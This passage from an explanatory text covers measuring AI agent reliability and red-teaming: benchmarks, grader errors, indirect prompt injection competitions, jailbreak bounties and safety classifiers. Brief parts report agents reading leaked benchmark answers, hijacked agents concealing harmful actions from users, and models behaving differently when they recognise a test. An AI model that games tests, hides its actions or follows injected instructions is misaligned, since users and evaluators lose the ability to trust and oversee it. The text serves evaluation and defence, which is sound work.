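For each kind of change, the score was the accuracy under the new conditions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. The overall reliability score was the average of consistency, robustness to the changes, and predictability, which measured how well the stated confidence matched the results. Consistency here covered the actions and resources an agent used as well as the outcome.

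Rabanser and colleagues scored safety separately because an average can hide a rare but disastrous action. They used GPT-4o to check the records for violations such as a wrong refund or a missing identity check.

The published version corrects the consistency measure. As Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains, the original formula overestimated the variation between runs, so any task whose runs didn't all have the same result scored 0. A task solved in four of five runs now scores 0.36, and the conclusions about consistency are based on this more lenient measure.

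#### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. On τ-bench, reliability improved moderately over the 24 months, but on GAIA it barely improved. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

The agents handled technical faults and changed formats well, but many did worse when given reworded instructions. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a different web search. The agents also tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

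Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, especially Anthropic's, although overconfidence remained severe on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. In the tracker's combined results, the most accurate of the 15 agents had an accuracy of 80.0%. Its discrimination score was 0.54, and random guessing would score 0.50, so its confidence ratings would have been almost useless for deciding which answers to check.

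Comparing accuracy with reliability requires care because the two scales work differently. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87, partly because an agent that fails a task every time is scored as consistent. The least accurate agent had an outcome consistency of 0.80, while agents with accuracies between 44% and 67% scored from 0.55 to 0.73. An agent that improves from failing most tasks to solving half of them may therefore become less consistent, even though the later version is better. This effect doesn't explain the findings on discrimination or rewording, because those measures don't reward consistent failure.

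#### Limits of the study

There are only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one scaffold per benchmark. The choice of scaffold can matter a lot. The same group reports in *HAL*, Princeton University's general agent leaderboard, that Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better on another benchmark with a different scaffold that the group declared the benchmark solved after correcting some grading errors.

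Setting the temperature to zero probably made some agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The confidence scores came from asking the agent, which is the only method most customers have, but other methods might better distinguish successes from failures.

Rewording can also change how hard a task is. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version asks for the population of Paris, which saves the agent a step. If other rewritten versions left out useful details, part of the measured sensitivity to wording would come from the agent responding reasonably to a different question.

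The researchers also had to repair the test. Some agents could open a file containing the right answer, and others went straight to GAIA answers that people had posted online. Every task with an Excel file failed because a piece of software was missing. Faults like these can make an agent look consistent for reasons unrelated to its ability.

The results are also becoming outdated. In late November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 agents, none released after May, and the group had paused adding new models to its main leaderboard. It is unknown whether the newest models have closed the gap.

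#### Whether better models will make the tests unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate tests of reliability are redundant only for an agent with perfect accuracy, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which a company can learn not to give it, while another may fail on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues also expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

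The limits on pass^k given above determine how large such differences can be. At 80% accuracy, the chance of five right answers in a row can be anywhere from 33% to 80%. At 99%, it must be between 95% and 99%. The objection therefore becomes stronger as accuracy on a particular task approaches 100%, and a company whose agent gets 99.9% of routine claims right has little to gain from measuring consistency on those claims. It could still learn something from rewording them, since an agent that is highly accurate on one set of wordings may still make many errors on another.

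How much reliability a company needs depends on whether someone checks the output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Testing relations between outputs

Unlike the measures so far, a *metamorphic test* doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. It changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether the new output is as expected. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes four steps: choose an input, transform it, run the system on both versions, and check the relation between the outputs. In its example, a classifier labels film reviews as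 positive, neutral or negative. "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should get the same label, so if they don't, at least one label is wrong.

The expense systems could have tests such as these:

| System | Change to the input | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Ask the same question in other words | Same verdict |
| Chatbot | Ask whether the dinner is forbidden instead of allowed | Opposite answer |
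| Classifier | Spell the restaurant's name differently | Almost the same score |
| Classifier | Raise the price per head from $62 to $90 | Probability of breaking policy does not fall |

The classifier from the first section would fail the third test, because it scored a dinner at 0.31 and then at 0.52 when the spelling changed. Comparing scores exposes more faults than comparing verdicts, because a score can change a lot without crossing the threshold.

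A failed test does not show which of the two outputs is wrong. A test can also pass when both outputs are wrong, as when a chatbot wrongly rejects taxi fares however the request is worded. The test is valid only if the expected relation between the outputs suits the system's task. "Good" and "excellent" should get the same label from this classifier, but different scores from one that predicts star ratings.

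*Property-based tests* check a rule that every acceptable output must follow, usually on many automatically generated inputs. The expense chatbot should never approve more than the employee claimed, and any section of the policy it cites should exist. For agents, some rules apply to the steps they take. An airline agent that changes a booking without first confirming the customer's identity fails the test, even if the booking ends up correct. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends more tests of this kind because many of an agent's failures are visible only in the record of its steps. The paper observes that developers often inspect these records when something goes wrong but seldom turn what they find into automatic tests.

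*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) is a case study of a marketing chatbot that had to pass five kinds of check before each release. One check required answers to cite evidence whenever a question called for looking something up. Over 38 test runs, the checks identified two versions as bad enough to withdraw, and both would have passed without the evidence rule. The study covers only one product and two such failures, and the rule detects missing citations but not misleading ones.

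#### When a violation is more than chance

If a chatbot's answers vary between runs, it can answer two wordings of the same question differently by chance. Suppose an employee asks whether they can claim a taxi fare, and the chatbot says yes in 90% of runs with either wording. If a tester runs each wording once, the two answers will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, even though the wording has no effect.

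A tester can correct for this by also measuring how often two runs of the same wording disagree. Let p be the chance of a "claimable" verdict with the first wording and q the chance with the second. Then

disagreement between wordings = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average disagreement within a wording = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

and the first minus the second is (p − q)². The excess is zero when the wording makes no difference and grows with the size of the effect. If q is 55% instead of 90%, the wordings disagree 46% of the time, compared with about 34% for two runs of the same wording, an excess of about 12 points.

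For a single question, the tester can compare the two sets of runs directly. Suppose 20 runs of one wording give 18 "claimable" verdicts and 20 runs of the other give 11. If the wording had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). That is reasonable evidence that the wording matters if the tester chose this question in advance, but in a test of 100 questions, several such differences could appear by chance.

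A permutation test avoids this problem by testing all the questions together. A computer shuffles the runs between the two wordings within each question, then recalculates the excess disagreement over the whole set, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real excess is larger than in nearly all the shuffled versions, wording probably matters. The shuffling assumes that the runs are interchangeable, so the tester should alternate between the wordings; otherwise the effect of a busier server in the afternoon could be mistaken for an effect of wording.

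Tests with a right answer need a similar change. Developers of ordinary software require a test to pass, but developers of an agent might require it to pass in 95% of runs. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure (see the section on statistics), so most teams will be able to do that many runs only for their most important tests.

#### Sensitivity to wording or to grading

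Researchers disagree about how much of the measured sensitivity to wording is real and how much comes from crude grading. Many benchmarks compare the model's answer with a stored answer. If a casually worded question leads the model to write "about 2.1 million" when the stored answer is "2,100,000", a strict grader marks it wrong, although a person would accept it.

The Princeton results fit this explanation but do not prove it. GAIA requires answers to match the reference answer exactly, apart from small differences in format, while τ-bench checks whether the airline's database ends up in the right state, regardless of how the agent words its replies. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA, which could be partly due to the grading. It could also be because open-ended tasks offer more ways to go wrong, as Rabanser and colleagues believe.

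Grading the same answers both by strict matching and by human judgment of their meaning would help show how much of a drop in score comes from the grading. Suppose rewording lowers a chatbot's score from 80% to 65% under strict matching, but only from 84% to 80% when people judge the meaning. Then strict matching accounts for 11 of the 15 points lost. Those 11 points may still matter to a company whose software reads the chatbot's answers, because a program that expects "2,100,000" cannot process "about 2.1 million". For an employee reading the answer, only the other four points matter.

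### Errors of AI graders

People are too slow to judge thousands of answers, so testers often use another language model. The grader's mistakes then become part of the score. If a share a of the answers are right, and the grader passes a share s of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones,

observed pass rate = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Suppose the grader passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time gets a pass rate of 82%, which is close to its true accuracy only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If the chatbot improves to 90%, its pass rate rises to 88.5%, so the measured improvement is about a third smaller than the real one. A tester who has people mark a sample of the same answers can estimate how often the grader passes right and wrong answers, then use those rates to calculate the chatbot's true accuracy. This correction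 fails if the grader passes a different share of the new version's wrong answers, for example because they are more persuasive.

Testers often report agreement between graders as *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In Maiorano's case study, an AI grader and the release checks had a kappa of 0.13 on 60 answers. But they partly measured different things. The checks also covered delays and requests sent to the wrong component, which the grader could not detect from the text, while the grader found poor answers that the checks had missed. Low agreement may therefore be a reason to use both. To find out whether a grader is accurate, testers have to compare it with people who judge the same text by the same criteria.

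An unstable grader, like the one in the pilot described in the first section, also makes a stable system look inconsistent.

### Scoring wrong answers and abstentions

If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a system can only gain by guessing when it is unsure. Pan and colleagues instead count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning lacks support and passes the question to a person.

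To reward this, a tester can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −c for a wrong answer. If the system has a probability p of being right, answering earns an average of p − c(1 − p). This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, when

p > c / (1 + c)

A tester who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t sets the right-hand side equal to t and solves for the penalty:

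c = t / (1 − t)

| Answer only if confidence is above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

Marvin's game, with its 4-cent gains and 16-cent losses, used the fourth row.

The threshold should come from the costs to the user. If the employee has to check with the finance department when the system abstains, at a cost of k, and a wrong answer costs E, then compared with abstaining, a right answer saves k and a wrong one adds E − k. The penalty is the ratio of these amounts, (E − k)/k. With a $2 check and a $20 error, the penalty is 9 and the threshold is 90%. If an error costs $5, the penalty is 1.5 and the threshold is 60%.

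The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one chatbot answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another answers 75, gets 71 right and abstains on the rest.

| Penalty | Answers everything | Abstains on 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 71 |
| 1 | 60 | 67 |
| 4 | 0 | 55 |
| 9 | −100 | 35 |

The first chatbot wins only if the penalty is below about 0.56, meaning users would want an answer with as little as 36% confidence. The tester should tell both systems the penalty in advance because they need it to choose the right threshold. The report should also show how many questions each system answered, because a system that abstains on everything is useless but scores 0, which would tie with the first chatbot here if the penalty were 4.

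Abstaining raises the score only if a system can identify which of its answers are doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents would be more accurate if the answers they were least confident about were withheld. On GAIA, accuracy improved for most agents. On τ-bench, for most agents, this worked no better than withholding answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. A stricter penalty would lead the others to answer fewer questions, but their remaining answers would be wrong about as often as before.

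## Tests against deliberate misuse

Most users want a correct answer and find errors by accident, but a few look for errors to exploit. If the company turned the expense chatbot into an agent that could approve and pay claims, an employee might keep trying until the agent approved a forbidden claim, or a supplier might hide an instruction to the agent in an invoice. Such people lose little when an attempt fails and may need to succeed only once.

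Companies and governments test for deliberate misuse by having people attack a system, a practice known as *red-teaming*. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that succeed. The rate means little unless readers also know how many attacks were tried and how much effort went into them.

### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker can try many times and needs only one success, like the programmer in the last section who could run five attempts and keep one that worked, so the formula for pass@k applies. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

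| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An agent that approves 1% of forbidden claims may be good enough for honest employees, who submit few such claims and each only once. It will probably fail against someone willing to try 100 times.

Real attempts are not independent, so repeating the same attack usually helps less than the formula suggests. Some attacks nearly always work and others hardly ever do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured this for *agent hijacking*, also called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or website that an agent will read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 and updated that December, describes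 tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. Across five harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first attempt and 80% of the time within 25 attempts. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, almost all would have succeeded within 25. Roughly a fifth or more of the attacks must have had very little chance on each attempt.

Attackers who learn from their failures do much better than the formula suggests. The strongest attack already in the test set succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the agent's tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. It would take about 14 independent attempts at 11% to have the same chance of success. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't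 designed for. The model is now old, so neither percentage describes current agents, but the gap shows how much a test that uses only known attacks can underestimate the risk.

CAISI also recommends reporting each harmful task separately. Its five tasks ranged in severity from sending a stranger a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program, and an average gives them equal weight. A low success rate on a complicated task may also only reflect the agent's limited ability, in which case a more capable model could be more dangerous.

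### One competition, many success rates

In public competitions, many people attack the same systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, for prizes totalling $40,000. Each participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. They could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause.

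In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Users would rarely notice such an error, since few read the full log of an agent's actions.

The competition's results, published in March 2026, produce very different percentages depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Successes among all attempts, all models | 3.2% |
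| Successes among attempts that participants submitted for judging | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: successes among attempts | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: scenarios with at least one success | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: successes among attempts | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: harmful action carried out, concealed or not | about 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: scenarios with at least one success | 100% |

Of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Opus resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still defeated it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The resistance rate is useful for comparing models under similar pressure, while the number of scenarios defeated is closer to what a company needs to know if it expects determined attackers.

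An earlier competition, in March and April 2025, attracted almost 2,000 people and 1.8 million attempts. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got each of the 22 models to break its rules in every way the organisers had targeted. The success rate was about 3.4%, almost the same as in the later competition. But the people, models and scenarios were different, and the later competition usually required concealment as well, so the similarity doesn't show that agents had failed to improve.

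The organisers of the 2025 competition also selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. One attack per target defeated a model on 20% to 60% of the targets, and ten attacks per target defeated most models on close to 100%. Trying ten different attacks therefore seems to help more than repeating a single one, although these attacks had all worked at least once before.

An average over all participants also hides differences in skill. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few people had a disproportionate influence on the results. They identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models, and in four of the groups, a single person had contributed every attack. A company that expects to face a skilled attacker should give little weight to the average.

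Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' single-turn vulnerability, because real attackers would know less about the conversation and the agent's tools. Their reasoning about knowledge is reasonable, but a real attacker might also have months instead of weeks, more than one turn, or more skill than the average participant, any of which could push the rate above the competition's figure.

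A useful report of such a test therefore states who the attackers were, how skilled they were, what they could see and change, how much time and how many attempts they had, and what counted as success. It also has to state how often the system refused legitimate requests, because an agent that refused every request would have had an attack success rate of 0% in both competitions.

### Safety classifiers and false refusals

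Many AI companies use classifiers to check conversations and block those that look dangerous. As with the expense classifier, a lower threshold catches more bad cases but also blocks more good ones. The problem is worse here because attempts at serious misuse are rare.

Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, and in 100 of them users seek help with making a weapon. The table shows an invented classifier at three thresholds, followed by a two-stage system.

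| Setting | Dangerous conversations stopped | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95 of 100 | about 50,000 (5%) |
| Middle threshold | 90 of 100 | about 10,000 (1%) |
| High threshold | 60 of 100 | about 500 (0.05%) |
| Low threshold, then a second classifier | 90 of 100 | about 500 (0.05%) |

At the middle threshold, more than 99% of the refused conversations are harmless. In the last row, the first classifier refuses nothing. It passes everything it flags to a slower, more accurate classifier, which refuses 95% of the dangerous conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The second classifier examines only about 5% of the traffic. This works only if the second classifier can distinguish between conversations that the first scores similarly.

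#### Anthropic's bounty and public trial

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two tests of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak is a method that works for many different requests. Anthropic treats universal jailbreaks as the greatest danger because someone building a weapon would need answers to many questions.

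In the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one method. None of the 183 active participants succeeded in two months. But the prototype they tested refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so the result did not show that a usable product could be as safe.

Anthropic then improved the system and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which means about 440 attempts still worked. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance.

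A public trial with eight questions about chemical weapons followed in February 2025. The safeguards held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered a borderline case.

In January 2026, Anthropic published results for a new version of the system. The table compares the three rounds of human attacks.

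| | Bounty | Public trial | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | February 2025 | February 2025 | January 2026 |
| Participants | 183 | 339 | – |
| Estimated hours | over 3,000 | about 3,700 | over 1,700 |
| Attempts | – | over 300,000 | 198,000 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus a borderline case | 0 |

The first two results differ less than they appear to. If one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 such people has a 58% chance of containing nobody who can. The trial also made success easier in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out.

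#### The new version

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design like the one in the invented example. The first stage screens every conversation with a *probe*, a classifier that uses the model's internal calculations and needs very little compute. If the probe flags a conversation, a stronger classifier evaluates the question and answer together, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. The final decision combines the results of both classifiers.

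During a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or about 500 per million, compared with the earlier increase of 0.38 points, or 3,800 per million. The attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. Together, these results are better evidence than either alone, because they rule out the possibility that the system became safer simply by refusing more. But the attackers spent about half as many hours as the public trial's participants, so the lack of a universal jailbreak doesn't prove that the new version is harder to defeat.

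The results also depend on what Anthropic counted. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an attack succeeded if the answer earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. A minimum score is necessary because getting past the classifiers can make answers much worse. Some attack methods lowered the model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. But an answer just below the cut-off might still help someone. The hours are also approximate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the full research paper on the first version, explains that the researchers estimated them from usage logs, which would miss work done elsewhere.

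#### Limiting the number of attempts

None of these tests fully represents the defences of a real product. During the public trial, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged so that everyone attacked the same system. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the safeguards when it found a weakness.

Such monitoring can matter as much as the success rate per attempt. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. An attacker with one account then has a 17% chance of succeeding before losing it, however many times they are willing to try. An attacker who can open ten has an 84% chance. A company that reports a success rate should also report how many attempts its monitoring would allow in practice.

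OpenAI faced the same trade-off with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in stages because of the model's hacking abilities. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, warned that the extra checks could interrupt legitimate work, including computer defence, and sometimes tasks that did not appear to involve security. It gave no rate for these false alarms. On challenging requests more generally, OpenAI reports that Astra gave fewer unsafe answers than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless requests. Both can improve at once when a model gets better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

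### Hours of expert work

A success rate averages over attackers of every level. Testers can also measure how long skilled attackers take to defeat a system. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak that was already public against the first model. The second took an expert more than 7 hours and required developing a new universal jailbreak.

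The 40-fold increase is evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it doesn't describe the whole industry. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by then, and some recent models still fell to basic methods that anyone could find. Protection also varied within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, put the time needed to jailbreak one model at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A buyer who reads only the first figure would badly overestimate the protection against, say, fraud. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak either, and UK AISI concluded that the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters more than the model's capability.

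Hours of work, like attempts, are not interchangeable. The public trial took 339 people about 3,700 hours to produce one clear universal jailbreak, while UK AISI's expert defeated a different system in little more than a working day. The time needed also depends on the testers' access. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, versions with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could examine the others separately. Testers with this much help should find weaknesses sooner than an outsider would, which is useful for repairing them but makes the time a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

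Needing 7 hours to break a model may discourage a casual user, but a well-funded group can easily spend that long. Once one person publishes a working method, others can use it in minutes, as happened with the first of the two models.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that the testers did not find one with the time and access they had. The value of that evidence depends on how good the testers are at finding weaknesses.

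Suppose a system has a 50% chance of containing a weakness that a determined criminal would eventually discover. If a team that finds 95% of such weaknesses tests the system and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the team finds only 20% of them, the chance falls only to 44%. Giving a team systems with known weaknesses is one way to estimate its skill. Given UK AISI's record, its failure to find a weakness would be much stronger evidence that a system is secure than the same failure by a team that has never defeated any system.

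The estimate can change when attackers get better tools. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that could defeat even the best-defended systems.

An attack can also appear to fail because of a grading mistake. In Anthropic's public trial, the automatic grader declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% for one of the eight questions. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of submissions. Most participants who met this problem resubmitted their answers, and Anthropic regraded the attempts of two people who had stopped one question short. A 0.26% error rate would hardly affect an average, but it could change the headline result of a test that a single success decides.

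Tests can also mislead if a system recognises them and behaves differently, as UK AISI observed in a few cases. This problem may be growing. Forkast reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of the samples that Apollo Research examined at high reasoning effort.

### Why fixed sets of attacks go stale

Running the same attacks on every new model takes little work and makes the results easy to compare. But developers learn about published attacks and train their models to resist them, while real attackers move on to new ones. When testers also switched to new attacks in CAISI's tests, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

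Test results also depend on which models the attacks were first used against. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. None of the attacks that had defeated Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had defeated Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A set of attacks collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look completely safe. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same asymmetry. If a company uses several models, an attack that defeats the strongest one is likely to threaten the rest.

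New models have an advantage in such a comparison. Of the attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may well be safer, but the set included attacks that people had developed against the older model, and nobody had yet spent three weeks looking for the newer one's weaknesses.

Old attacks are still useful for detecting regressions. OpenAI checked that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, then ran new automated attacks. On OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attackers would also have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring, which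 the refusal rate does not include, but they might use attacks that are not in the test.

Gray Swan has responded to the problem by repeating its hijacking competition with new scenarios and current models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, including the surrounding software. The new rounds keep the attacks up to date but make it harder to measure progress, because a lower success rate in a later round could come from safer models, harder scenarios or less skilled participants. Including the same older model in every round would help separate these explanations. If attacks on it succeeded as often as before while attacks on newer models succeeded less often, the newer models would probably be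 safer.
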